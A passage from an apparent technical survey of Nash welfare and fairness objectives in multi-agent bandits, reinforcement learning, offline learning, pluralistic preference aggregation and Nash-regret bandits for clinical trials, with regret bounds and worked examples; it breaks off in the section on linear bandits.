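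Because rewards accumulate over rounds, the learner can manage without a lottery in each round. Agrawal and Devanur give a faster version of their algorithm that does this. It pulls the arm with the highest weighted sum of optimistic rewards, where each agent's weight is the slope of the objective at the averages so far. For the geometric mean, the weight is proportional to one over the agent's average reward, so agents who have received little count for more. In the four-against-six example, the learner compares 4 divided by the minority's average with 6 divided by the majority's. It ends up alternating between the arms, and the minority's arm gets 40% of the pulls, the same share as under the best lottery.

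Accumulation makes the problem harder in another way when an adversary chooses the rewards. In *No-regret Algorithms for Fair Resource Allocation*, Sinha, Joshi and colleagues (2023) apply a family of fairness functions to agents' accumulated rewards and compare the learner with the best fixed allocation in hindsight. They say the problem is difficult because the objective doesn't split into a separate score for each round. The value of a reward depends on what the agent has received before and will receive later, as it did for goods that arrive in an adversarial order.

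## Reinforcement learning with one reward function per agent

In many problems, unlike in a bandit, today's choice changes which options are available tomorrow. Vaccinating one district, for example, changes how a disease spreads through the others. Reinforcement learning usually models such problems as Markov decision processes. In the version that Mandal and Gan study, the learner goes through T episodes of H steps each. At each step it is in one of S states and takes one of A actions. The state and the action determine a reward between 0 and 1 for each of the N agents and the probabilities of the next state.

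A policy gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, and its value under a policy is its expected return, which lies between 0 and H. Mandal and Gan score a policy by the product of the agents' values. With one state and one step, this is the product objective for multi-agent bandits.

### Four axioms for policies

Mandal and Gan adapt Kaneko and Nakamura's axioms to scores for policies. Three carry over directly: Pareto optimality (the score rises if some agent gains and none loses), anonymity, and the axiom that only the ratios of the agents' values matter. The fourth, continuity, requires that if a policy's score lies between the scores of two others, some mixture of those two has the same score as the first.

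If each state has at least four actions, any score that meets all four axioms is an increasing function of the Nash product. The proof uses actions whose rewards are the same in every state, so a policy that always takes one action gives each agent H times its reward for that action, regardless of how states follow one another. Ranking these policies is then the same as ranking fixed lists of utilities, a problem Kaneko and Nakamura had already solved.

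Two other common objectives, minimum welfare and generalised Gini welfare, fail the axiom on value ratios. Minimum welfare is the lowest value of any agent. Generalised Gini welfare ranks the agents by value and takes a weighted sum of their values, with larger weights for those who are worse off. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses generalised Gini welfare to train fair policies.

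A counterexample from Mandal and Gan has one state and two actions. Agent 1 gets a reward of 1 from the first action and 0 from the second, while agent 2 gets 0.25 and 0.75. The even policy takes each action half the time, and the tilted policy takes the first action three quarters of the time. The last two rows of the table divide agent 1's rewards by 4, which leaves all the ratios unchanged.

| Policy | Values per step | Minimum | Gini with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Product |
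|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5, 0.5 | **0.5** | **0.5** | 0.25 |
| Tilted | 0.75, 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.488 | **0.281** |
| Even, rescaled | 0.125, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.238 | 0.063 |
| Tilted, rescaled | 0.188, 0.375 | **0.188** | **0.244** | **0.070** |

Rescaling reverses the ranking under the minimum and under Gini welfare, but not under the product. The minimum also fails Pareto optimality, since it ignores gains to anyone who is not worst-off. (So does the product when some agent's value is zero, as mentioned earlier.)

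Gini welfare with positive, strictly decreasing weights meets the other three axioms, so the choice between it and Nash welfare depends only on the axiom about ratios. That axiom has little appeal when the agents' rewards share a unit, such as months of survival in a drug trial.

A planner who is unsure which welfare function to use can compare a few policies instead. Kim, Moondra and colleagues construct a set of policies such that, for every p up to 1, at least one policy achieves at least a chosen fraction of the best possible p-mean. The size of the set grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest rewards. In their health-care example, three policies are enough to guarantee 0.6 of the best possible p-mean.

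### A guarantee for each agent

Mandal and Gan also prove that the Nash policy gives each agent at least 1/N of its value under the policy that maximises the minimum value across agents, as long as some policy gives every agent a positive value. The reason is the same as for divisible goods. If the planner switches from the Nash policy to any other, the agents' ratios of new to old value add up to at most N, so no ratio can exceed N. Since this holds for every alternative policy, each agent gets at least 1/N of the most it could get under any policy.

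The factor 1/N is the best possible. Suppose one action gives each of ten agents a reward of 0.01, while another gives nine of them 1 and the tenth almost nothing. A policy that maximises the minimum reward always takes the first action. The Nash policy takes the second action about 90% of the time, which raises the reward of nine agents from 0.01 to 0.90 per step and lowers the tenth agent's from 0.01 to 0.001.

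### Planning over occupancy measures

With a single reward function, one can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. In Bellman's equation, the value of a state is the maximum, over actions, of the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. This works because returns add up, so the best way to continue from a state does not depend on what happened before or what might have happened instead. When the objective is a product of the agents' values, the best way to continue can depend on either.

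Suppose two towns each have one unit of water, and there is a 50% chance of rain, which would bring town 1 a second unit. If it stays dry, a planner can send a tanker with one more unit to either town, or split the load, which wastes some of it and gives each town 0.45. If the planner considers only the dry state, a coin toss between the towns maximizes the product of their expected totals, which are 1.5 each. But with the chance of rain included, town 1 expects 1.75 and town 2 expects 1.25. If the planner instead always sends the tanker to town 2 in dry weather, both towns expect 1.5, and the product rises from 2.19 to 2.25.

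Planning for all states at once solves this problem. A policy's occupancy measure q_h(s, a) is the probability that the learner is in state s at step h and takes action a. Agent i's value is then

V_i = Σ q_h(s, a) r_i(s, a),

where r_i is agent i's reward function and the sum runs over all steps, states and actions. The value is linear in q, even though it is not linear in the policy's action probabilities.

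The constraints on q are linear too. At the first step, the probabilities must match the starting distribution. At each later step, the probability of being in a state must equal the total probability of moving into it from the step before. Maximising the sum of log V_i under these constraints is a concave problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. Dividing q_h(s, a) by the probability of being in state s at step h then gives the policy.

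### Regret with unknown transitions

A learner usually has to discover how its actions affect the state. Mandal and Gan's algorithm keeps a confidence set of transition probabilities for each state and action, based on the transitions observed so far. Before each episode, it searches for the policy and the transition probabilities within these sets that together give the highest Nash product, then follows that policy throughout the episode. Regret is the best policy's Nash product minus the learner's, summed over T episodes.

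1. With high probability, the true transition probabilities stay within the confidence sets throughout. As with UCB, an episode's regret is then at most the optimistic product minus the true product of the policy the learner used.
2. No value exceeds H, so an error in one agent's value changes the product by at most H^(N−1) times that error.
3. The errors in one agent's value add up to order H²S√(AT) over T episodes, ignoring logarithms. Adding up the N agents' errors and multiplying by H^(N−1) gives N H^(N+1) S√(AT).

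Mandal and Gan also prove a lower bound of order N(H/2)^N √(SAT). In their hard problem, the learner first moves through a tree of states to a leaf and takes an action there. It then enters either a good state, which gives every agent 1 per step, or a bad state, which gives them nothing, and it stays there for most of the episode. Each leaf and action leads to the good state with probability 1/2, except for one combination, where the probability is 1/2 + Δ. Missing that combination costs roughly

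((1/2 + Δ)^N − (1/2)^N) H^N ≥ 2NΔ(H/2)^N

in an episode. If Δ is of order √(SA/T), the learner can't find the combination quickly enough to avoid missing it in a constant fraction of episodes.

Both bounds grow exponentially with the number of agents, N, while the upper bounds for minimum and Gini welfare don't depend on N. The Nash product can be as large as H^N, but the other two scores cannot exceed H, so the difference in bounds doesn't necessarily mean that the Nash objective is far harder to learn.

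| Objective | Bound on regret | Highest possible score in an episode | Bound divided by that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product, upper bound | N H^(N+1) S√(AT) | H^N | N H S√(AT) |
| Nash product, lower bound | N(H/2)^N √(SAT) | H^N | N√(SAT)/2^N |
| Minimum and Gini, upper bound | H²S√(AT) | H | H S√(AT) |

After this division, the upper bound for the product is only N times the bound for the other two objectives, and the lower bound shrinks as agents are added. All the agents in the hard problem have the same rewards, so their geometric mean equals the value of any one of them. Under the geometric mean, the problem would be equally hard for any number of agents.

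Even after rescaling, the upper bound is about 65,000 times the lower one with ten agents, 20 steps and ten states. With five actions, the upper bound doesn't rule out a score of zero in every episode until there have been about 20 million episodes, even if the best policy has the highest possible product.

Scoring policies by the geometric mean removes the factor H^N, but the objective is again steep near zero. A Markov decision process in which each action leads to a rewarding state with an unknown probability can reproduce the bandit problem of Zhang and colleagues, so their lower bound of order T^((N−1)/N) applies here too.

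### Other concave objectives

Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, study an α-fair objective. It is the sum over agents of V_i^(1−α)/(1−α), or of log V_i when α = 1, where V_i is agent i's value. They assume that every reward is at least ε/H, which keeps every V_i at or above ε and so avoids the region near zero where the objective is steep. For large T, their regret is of order N H²S√(AT)/ε^α, up to logarithmic factors.

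For the sum of logs, this bound is N H²S√(AT)/ε. Dividing by N gives a bound for the log of the geometric mean that no longer depends on the number of agents. The difficulty is now the factor 1/ε, which is 1,000 when ε = 0.001. Ju and colleagues say that the constant ε^(−α) falls as α rises, but this is true only if ε is above 1. With ε = 0.1, it rises from 10 at α = 1 to 100 at α = 2.

Planning over occupancy measures becomes impractical with very many states. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust a policy's parameters step by step in the direction that raises the objective. *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021) applies this idea to concave functions of several returns and points out that the usual estimate of the direction is then biased. For the sum of logs, each agent's contribution is weighted by one over its value,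 and the learner has to estimate that value. If the true value is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the estimate is correct on average, but the average weight is about 1.33 instead of 1. Ju and colleagues mistakenly call this kind of direction estimate unbiased.

Because of this bias, earlier guarantees needed on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to get within ε of the best score, where ε is now the target accuracy. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, correct the bias by occasionally drawing a large batch of episodes. Their method needs only on the order of 1/ε² samples, the same as for a single reward function. For an accuracy of 0.01, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100 million, ignoring constants. They also show that if the objective is smooth enough, the largest part of the bias cancels and a standard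 method achieves the same rate. The sum of logs is smooth enough whenever values have a positive lower bound.

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) treats concave functions of occupancy measures more generally, including objectives for exploration and for imitating an expert. It adds a small constant inside the logarithms of its entropy objectives. Doing the same to the sum of logs would remove its scale invariance.

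### Expected returns and actual returns

All the scores so far use expected returns, so a policy can score well even if it is unfair in every episode. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) therefore takes the geometric mean of the returns in each episode and then the expectation. This changes the best policy in the example with the two towns.

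| Plan for dry weather | Expected totals | Geometric mean of expected totals | Expected geometric mean of actual totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the tanker to town 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | **1.500** | 1.414 |
| Toss a coin | 1.75, 1.25 | 1.479 | 1.414 |
| Split the load | 1.725, 1.225 | 1.454 | **1.432** |

Under the first plan, town 1 gets no extra water in dry weather because it would have received some if it had rained. This is reasonable if the same two towns face many episodes, since the totals then even out. If there is only one episode, the plan is hard to justify to town 1, and splitting the load seems better. Kim, Moondra and colleagues likewise recommend using expected returns when a policy runs many times and rewards accumulate, and actual returns when a single run matters most.

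*Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards* (2019) defines regret by comparing a concave function of the best policy's expected average rewards with the same function of the average rewards the learner actually obtains. Even a learner that follows the best policy from the start can have some regret under this definition, because its actual rewards can differ from their expected values by chance.

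Planning is much harder when the score uses actual returns rather than expected returns. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected geometric mean on every problem, even when the environment is known and involves no chance. In their proof, indivisible goods arrive one at a time, and each action gives the current good to one agent, so finding the best policy means solving the NP-hard problem of dividing the goods optimally. If the score used expected returns, a lottery could in effect split each good, and the problem would be easy.

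The learner may also need to remember what each agent has received. In another example from Fan and colleagues, one of N agents, chosen at random, receives 1. The learner then gives 1 to every agent except one of its choice. A learner that remembers who was served first leaves that agent out, so everyone ends up with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. The current state is the same whichever agent was served first, so a policy that depends only on the state leaves out the right agent with probability 1/N. Any other choice leaves someone with nothing and makes the geometric mean 0, so its expected value is 1/N.

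Welfare Q-learning stores a list of predicted future returns, one per agent, for every state and action. It adds these to the returns so far and picks the action whose totals give the highest welfare. The predictions converge, but the resulting policy need not be optimal. In a simulated taxi service with several routes, the algorithm achieved higher Nash welfare than the best weighted sum of rewards, which favoured the shortest routes. Welfare Q-learning learned more slowly as the number of routes grew.

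### Learning from a fixed dataset

In medicine and some other fields, trying out untested policies is too risky, so the learner has to rely on records of past decisions. The main danger is that a policy looks good only because the data contain little about what it would do. Ju and colleagues therefore lower the estimated rewards wherever the data are sparse. The loss is then at most 2N/ε^α times the uncertainty about the steps the best policy takes.

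In *FairDICE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) maximise the sum of the logs of the agents' expected returns, minus β times a penalty for departing from the occupancy measure of the data. They describe the problem without the penalty as a sequential version of the Eisenberg-Gale programme. Their algorithm learns a weight for each agent, which at the optimum is one over that agent's return, and uses these weights to score the actions in the dataset. In tasks with continuous actions, it then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, emphasising those with high scores.

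With the penalty, the weights are also enough to identify the Nash policy. Suppose one action is worth (1, 0) to two agents and another is worth (0, 1). The Nash lottery gives each agent 0.5, so both weights are 2. Without the penalty, every lottery has the same weighted sum under these weights, including one that gives agent 2 nothing. With the penalty, only one policy maximises the weighted sum, and it also maximises the penalised Nash objective.

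Kim, Lee and colleagues trained policies on records of random movement in a small maze with a separate goal for each of three agents. Compared with maximising total return, the Nash objective lowered the total by only about 5% and raised Jain's fairness index, which is 1 when all returns are equal, from 0.50 to 0.996. On simulated robots with continuous movements, they reported results that matched or beat other methods and hardly depended on β.

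The robot results did not hold up. A programming error in the published code was found by Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*. The code multiplied every action's weight by every other action's term in the objective. After summation, all the actions had the same weight, so the program imitated the data and made no adjustment for fairness, which explains why β seemed not to matter. The original authors confirmed the error.

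With the error fixed, performance depended strongly on β, and most values gave worse results than plain imitation. After tuning, the corrected algorithm was clearly better on only one of the robot datasets and about equal on most of the others. Having to tune β is a serious drawback because someone with only a fixed dataset can't test different values.

Adema and colleagues reproduced the results on small discrete problems once they had the original code. They also tested the algorithm on data in which 80% of the visits were to one of the three goals. It partly corrected this bias, reaching a fairness index of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 on balanced data. In a new problem with 100 agents, it came close to a fair policy when it learned from random decisions but failed when it learned from biased ones. This failure is worrying for practical use because records of past decisions are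 often biased.

### Combining preferences from human feedback

Developers often train language models with human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted reward. Most systems pool people's comparisons into one reward model, which hides disagreements among them.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, instead learn a separate reward function for each party, meaning a person or a group, and choose one policy with a high geometric mean of the parties' expected rewards. In their example, half the population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. The pooled comparisons show no difference between the three responses, so a pooled model might choose A or C and leave half the population with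 nothing. The geometric mean selects B. (A coin toss between A and C would give both halves the same expected reward as B, but this part of the paper considers only policies without lotteries.)

The method assumes that each party's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the parties' weights differ in only r independent ways. This lets each party's comparisons help to estimate the others' rewards. The algorithm then chooses the policy with the highest geometric mean under the least favourable rewards that are consistent with the data. With n comparisons from each of N parties, its loss in Nash welfare is at most of order

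C√((r² + r²d log d/N + log N)/n),

where C measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. With 1,000 features, 1,000 parties and r = 3, the expression in the inner brackets is about 80, compared with roughly 1,000 if each party's rewards had to be learned separately. Zhong and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order C√(r/n). In their simulations with 24 parties in three groups, pooled models kept a substantial loss even with more data.

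The same upper bound holds for the average and for the minimum of the parties' rewards. The geometric mean is much harder to learn in bandits, but it has the same bound here because Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward that is large enough to keep all rewards away from zero.

In the standard model, the probability that a party prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding a constant to all rewards leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons can't determine what the constant should be. But the Nash choice depends on it, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. As the constant grows, ranking responses by the product of their rewards approaches ranking them by the sum.

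A fixed constant also removes the protection against exaggeration that Moulin valued in the Nash product. A party that always picks its favourite, instead of usually picking it, appears to have larger differences between its rewards, and with the constant included, this gives it more influence over the choice of policy. Zhong and colleagues assume that parties report their preferences honestly, and they cite later work by Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) showing that such methods, including their own, don't always make honesty the best strategy.

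## When each round is a different person: Nash regret in multi-armed bandits

In the problems so far, each agent's utility depends on many of the learner's decisions. Nash regret, the measure that Barman and colleagues propose for clinical trials, instead treats each round as a different person. Suppose a learner chooses one of K drugs for each of T patients in turn. Let μ be the mean benefit of the best drug, between 0 and 1. Let r_t be the expected benefit of the patient in round t, averaged over the earlier patients' results and any random choices the learner makes. Nash regret is

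μ − (r_1 × r_2 × … × r_T)^(1/T).

Average regret uses the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean. Simple regret, another common measure, depends only on the patient in the last round. Scoring actual outcomes wouldn't work either, because even if everyone gets the best drug and it cures 90% of them, a single failure makes the geometric mean of the outcomes zero.

Nash regret is never below average regret, so lower bounds on average regret also apply to Nash regret. No algorithm can therefore guarantee Nash regret below order √(K/T) on every problem.

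### The price of exploration

Suppose one of ten drugs always works and the other nine never do. A learner picks a drug at random in 1% of rounds and gives the good one in the rest. Patients in the random rounds have an expected benefit of 0.1, and the others have a benefit of 1. The average across all rounds is 0.991, which is 0.9% below the best possible. The geometric mean is 0.1^0.01, or about 0.977, which is 2.3% below the best possible.

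More generally, a patient given one of K drugs at random expects at least μ/K. If a small fraction f of patients are assigned this way and the rest get the best drug, the geometric mean falls by a fraction of at most about f log K, compared with at most f for the average. Since log K is only 6.9 even for 1,000 drugs, Nash regret can stay low despite some random exploration.

Exploration on a fixed schedule is not, because one patient who is certain to get a useless drug makes the geometric mean zero.

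### Why ordinary UCB fails

UCB makes no random choices, so its exploration can follow a fixed schedule. Barman and colleagues give an example with two drugs. Drug 2 always works, and drug 1 works with probability (2e)^(−T), which is about 10^(−735) for 1,000 patients. Drug 1 will almost certainly never work during the trial. UCB then receives the same results in every run, so it always gives drug 1 to the same patients.

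There are at least log T of these patients. After fewer than log T pulls, drug 1's margin of √(2 log T / n) is above √2, or 1.41. After T/2 pulls, drug 2's bound is only 1 + √(4 log T / T), which is below 1.4 when T is above 25 log T. UCB would have gone back to drug 1 before then. Each patient on the schedule has an expected benefit of at most e^(−T), so the geometric mean is at most

(e^(−T))^(log T / T) = 1/T.

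Nash regret is therefore at least 1 − 1/T, or 0.999 for 1,000 patients. Average regret is only about 0.012, because UCB gives drug 1 to 12 patients.

The example requires a mean that shrinks exponentially as the trial gets larger. If drug 1 worked for one patient in 1,000, UCB's Nash regret in a trial of this size would be at most about 0.08. The example still rules out any useful bound for UCB that covers all problems.

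Running an ordinary bandit algorithm on the logarithms of the rewards is not enough either. Barman and colleagues point out that the standard guarantees require rewards in a limited range, but the logarithm of a reward between 0 and 1 can be arbitrarily far below zero.

### The Nash confidence bound

The algorithm that Barman and colleagues propose has two phases. It first picks arms uniformly at random for 16√(KT log T / log K) rounds. After that, it pulls the arm with the highest Nash confidence bound, which for an arm with average reward m after n pulls is

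m + 4√(m log T / n).

The margin is proportional to the square root of the average reward, so it is ten times narrower for an arm that averages 0.01 than for one that averages 1. A drug that has never worked has a margin of zero, and the learner doesn't return to it while any other drug has a positive average. Dropping a drug after one or two failures would be reckless, but the random phase tests every drug many times first.

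Narrow margins are justified in the same way as in the multi-agent algorithm of Zhang and colleagues. They are useful here because a small absolute error in the estimates can be a large fraction of μ when the best drug helps only a few patients.

The regret bound only needs proof when μ is at least of order √(K log K log T / T), because Nash regret never exceeds μ and the bound holds automatically when μ is smaller. For μ this large, three facts hold throughout the second phase with probability at least 1 − 4/T.

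1. The best arm's Nash confidence bound never falls below μ.
2. The learner never pulls an arm whose mean is below a threshold of order √(K log K log T / T). The bounds of such arms stay below μ.
3. An arm that the learner pulls n times in total has a mean of at least μ − 8√(μ log T / (n − 1)). At its last pull, its bound was at least as high as the best arm's and therefore at least μ, so its mean can't be far below μ.

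By the f log K rule, the random phase lowers the geometric mean by a fraction of at most about 16√(K log K log T / T). In the second phase, an arm with n pulls falls short of μ by a fraction of order √(log T / (μn)). This shortfall affects at most n of the T factors in the product, so it lowers the log of the geometric mean by order √(n log T / μ) / T. The sum over the K arms is largest when the pulls are spread evenly, where it is of order √(K log T / (μT)). Multiplying by μ gives a loss of order √(μK log T / T), which is at most √(K log T / T).

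The random phase causes the extra factor of √(log K) in the total. Barman and colleagues remove it in a second version that explores until some arm's rewards add up to a fixed multiple of log T. This takes on the order of K log K log T / μ rounds, so exploration is shorter when the best drug is better. It adds regret of order K log K log T / T, which is negligible for large T. Nash regret is then of order √(K log T / T), within a factor of √(log T) of the best possible.

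The bound with the better rate has a much larger constant, about 3,000 instead of 32. With ten arms, it falls below 1 only after about two billion patients, while the other bound does so after a few hundred thousand.

Both versions need to know T in advance. A third version guesses the number of rounds and doubles the guess each time it runs out, which multiplies the regret bound by a factor of log T. In each stage of W rounds, it has a 1/W² probability of spending the entire stage picking arms at random. This keeps every patient's expected benefit above zero in the shortest stages, which the main algorithm's guarantees are too weak to cover.

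These bounds are all worst-case. Barman and colleagues leave open what the best rate is when it can depend on the gaps between the arms' means, and Ghosh still listed this as an open problem in October 2026.

### Ordinary UCB after adaptive exploration

The special margins are unnecessary if the learner explores for long enough. In *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits*, Krishna, John and colleagues (2024) use a random exploration phase of the same fixed length, followed by ordinary UCB, and obtain Nash regret of order √(K/T) up to logarithmic factors. However, they assume that every arm's mean is above a minimum that shrinks as T grows. With their constants, this minimum is above 1 until T exceeds a billion, even with two arms, so no problem with rewards between 0 and 1 and a shorter horizon can satisfy the assumption.

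Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, remove the assumption by making the length of exploration depend on the data. Their algorithm, Welfarist-UCB, goes through all the arms in random order, then reshuffles and repeats. Each patient still has a 1/K chance of getting each drug, but the drugs get equal numbers of trials. Exploration stops when some arm with n pulls satisfies

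n > 192σ² log T / L²,

where L is the arm's average reward minus its margin and must be positive. The number σ describes how noisy the rewards are, and σ = 1/2 is large enough for any rewards between 0 and 1. The algorithm then switches to UCB.

By that point, each arm has been pulled on the order of σ² log T / μ² times, and UCB's margins are small compared with μ. With high probability, every arm that UCB pulls from then on has a mean of at least μ/2, so UCB can't keep returning to a drug with almost no benefit, as it did in the two-drug example. The second version of Barman and colleagues' algorithm pulls each arm only on the order of log T / μ times during exploration. That is too few for ordinary UCB when μ is small, so their algorithm needs the narrower margins.

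The longer exploration lowers the geometric mean by a fraction of order σ²K log K log T / (μ²T), or by order σ²K log K log T / (μT) in absolute terms. If μ is at least σ√(K log K log T / T), this loss is at most of order σ√(K log K log T / T). If μ is smaller, Nash regret is also below that threshold, because it can't exceed μ. Sarkar and colleagues therefore obtain a bound of order σ√(K log K log T / T), which includes a factor of √(log K) that Barman and colleagues' second version avoids.

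Welfarist-UCB also allows more kinds of reward than the Nash confidence bound, which requires non-negative rewards with a known upper limit. Welfarist-UCB works for all sub-Gaussian rewards, whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution, or rarer. Individual rewards can therefore be negative, as when a drug harms some patients, but the means must be non-negative for the geometric mean to make sense. The learner also has to know the sub-Gaussian parameter σ.

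Sarkar and colleagues tested the algorithm on 50 arms with rewards of 0 or 1 and means drawn evenly from 0.005 to 1. Averaged over 50 runs, its Nash regret fell much faster than that of the Nash confidence bound algorithm. The length of exploration probably explains much of the difference. The following table uses the published constants for a trial with a million patients and ten drugs, nine of them useless. The tenth works either for every patient or for one in ten.

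| Algorithm | Exploration rounds if the drug always works | Nash regret | Exploration rounds if it works for 1 in 10 | Nash regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash confidence bound, fixed exploration | 124,000 | 0.25 | 124,000 | 0.025 |
| Nash confidence bound, adaptive exploration | 522,000 | 0.70 | 1,000,000 | 0.090 |
| Welfarist-UCB | 9,600 | 0.02 | 960,000 | 0.089 |

Welfarist-UCB does best by far when the good drug always works, but it explores for nearly the whole trial when that drug is weak. In that case, the algorithm with fixed exploration gives most patients the right drug, and its Nash regret is less than a third of Welfarist-UCB's. The simulations didn't test this case, because the highest of 50 means drawn uniformly up to 1 is usually close to 1.

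Sarkar and colleagues also report better results than the older Nash confidence bound algorithm on 50 arms whose rewards are normally distributed, with means from 10 to 1,000 and a standard deviation of 20. Since that algorithm assumes rewards between 0 and 1, the comparison mainly shows that it doesn't suit such rewards.

### Keeping outcomes private

A patient's outcome influences which drugs later patients get, so someone who sees only the drug choices may be able to infer that outcome. *DP-NCB* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) adapts the Nash confidence bound to satisfy differential privacy. Changing one patient's outcome can then change the probability of any sequence of drug choices by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy.

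If patients trust the learner with their data, the learner can protect their privacy by adding noise to each drug's average. One outcome has little influence on an average over many patients, so a little noise is enough. The noise adds order K/(εT) to Nash regret, up to logarithmic factors. If patients don't trust the learner, each outcome needs noise before the learner sees it, and the extra regret is of order √(K/T)/ε. With ten drugs, a million patients and ε = 0.2, these terms are 0.00005 and 0.016, compared with 0.003 for √(K/T). Both rates are the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

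In simulations with 50 arms and ε = 0.2, the version for trusted learners had lower Nash regret over long runs than a private algorithm designed for average regret. It also avoided that algorithm's very high Nash regret on the two-drug example.

### Whom Nash regret protects

In this model, every patient's benefit from a drug comes from the same distribution, so the same drug is best for everyone in expectation. Krishna and colleagues give the example of a government programme that tests solar panels on houses across a region. Roofs and weather vary, but one type of panel probably works best overall. The households then have no reason to disagree about which panel is best, but they may disagree about who should get the experimental ones.

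Nash regret does not help when people need different things. Suppose 60% of patients respond only to drug A and 40% respond only to drug B, and the learner can't tell the two groups apart. Drug A has the higher mean, so giving it to everyone has a Nash regret of zero, although 40% of patients then have no chance of benefiting. In the bandit with ten agents split four to six, by contrast, the Nash lottery gave the minority's arm 40% of the pulls. The results differ because the multi-agent score multiplies the two groups' utilities, whereas Nash regret averages over the groups before multiplying.

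Even when everyone needs the same drug, early patients are protected only by a chance of getting it, and that chance can be tiny. In the two-drug example with a million patients, UCB gives the useless drug to 28 people, and its Nash regret is almost 1. Suppose the learner now has a one-in-a-million chance in each round of ignoring UCB and tossing a fair coin between the drugs. Those 28 people then have an expected benefit of about 0.0000005 each, and Nash regret falls to about 0.0004. In a typical run, about 28 people still get the useless drug, so Ghosh's measure, which is based on the drugs that patients actually receive, would remain close to 1.

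The coin makes such a difference because each patient's expected benefit enters the geometric mean with an exponent of 1/T. In a large trial, a low expected benefit for a few patients barely lowers the mean unless it is almost exactly zero. Barman and colleagues' version for unknown T also relies on this, since the chance of random treatment in a stage of 100 rounds is only one in 10,000. Low Nash regret therefore guarantees less to any one patient than the clinical motivation suggests. Both low Nash regret and low average regret limit total exploration.

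It is also debatable which kinds of luck should count. Nash regret averages over the choice of drug but treats each patient's place in the queue as fixed. If patients arrive in a random order, they all have the same expected benefit before the order is settled. The geometric mean of equal numbers is the same as their average, so from that standpoint Nash regret equals average regret. UCB's schedule in the two-drug example would then be a fair lottery that 28 patients lose. It is hard to see why choosing the drug at random should make a trial fair if ordering the queue at random does not.

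The order in which people arrive is often not random. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Sim, 2019) discusses real trials that shift patients towards the treatment that has worked better so far. Patients who join late get better odds, but sicker patients often can't wait. The odds also improve only if others enrol first, so not everyone could wait.

Sim also discusses Scott Saxman's objection that otherwise equal patients should not get unequal chances of the better treatment. Keeping the chances equal would be a poor remedy in the example with ten drugs, where every patient would have an expected benefit of 0.1. If the first 1% get random drugs and the rest get the good one, the expected benefit is still 0.1 for the first group but 1 for everyone else. Nobody is worse off, and the geometric mean rises from 0.1 to 0.977. The comparison is less clear in real trials, because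 an adaptive trial may need more patients to reach a reliable conclusion. Sim points out that it can give the worse treatment to more people than a trial with equal odds, even though they make up a smaller share of its patients.

A more basic objection is that a doctor who has reason to think one drug is better should always give it to the next patient. Sim argues that a trial which keeps giving some patients the less promising drug can be justified only by the total benefit to everyone. Nash regret also allows such a trial, since it penalizes exploration only somewhat more than average regret does. Always using the drug that looks best would satisfy the objection, but if the best drug happened not to work for the first few patients who got it, the learner might never try it again.

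## Nash regret in linear bandits

The algorithms in the previous section test every arm separately, which is impossible when there are more arms than patients. Suppose each treatment combines doses of several drugs. There are infinitely many combinations, but a result for one of them is evidence about others that contain the same drugs. In a linear bandit, each arm is a known list x of d numbers, such as the doses, and its mean reward is the inner product

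⟨x, θ⟩ = x₁θ₁ + … + x_dθ_d.

The weights θ are unknown but the same for every arm, so the learner has only d numbers to estimate. The bandit with K unrelated arms is the special case where d = K and each arm is a full dose of a single drug.

*Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits* (Sawarni, Pal and Barman, 2023) was the first paper to study Nash regret in linear bandits. As before, μ is the best arm's mean reward, and no arm may have a negative mean.

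### Why uniform exploration fails

Suppose a learner chooses doses of two drugs, A and B, where x₁ is the dose of A and x₂ is the dose of B. Only B works, so θ = (0, 1), but the learner doesn't know this. The arms are a full dose of B at (0, 1), no treatment at (0, 0), and 998 different doses of A alone, up to a full dose at (1, 0). An arm's mean reward is x₂, so the full dose of B has mean reward 1 and the other 999 arms have mean reward 0.

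If the learner picks arms uniformly, each exploring patient has an expected benefit of 0.001. By the f log K rule, this alone raises Nash regret by only about seven times the fraction of patients who explore. But only one exploring patient in 1,000 receives B, so the learner has to explore for a very long time. If every dose of A between 0 and 1 is available, a uniform choice over the arms picks B with probability zero, so exploring patients have an expected benefit of zero and Nash regret is as high as it can be.

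### Exploring with the right arms

LinNash, the algorithm that Sawarni and colleagues propose, starts with an exploration phase that lasts on the order of √T rounds. In each of these rounds, it tosses a fair coin to decide between two ways of choosing an arm.

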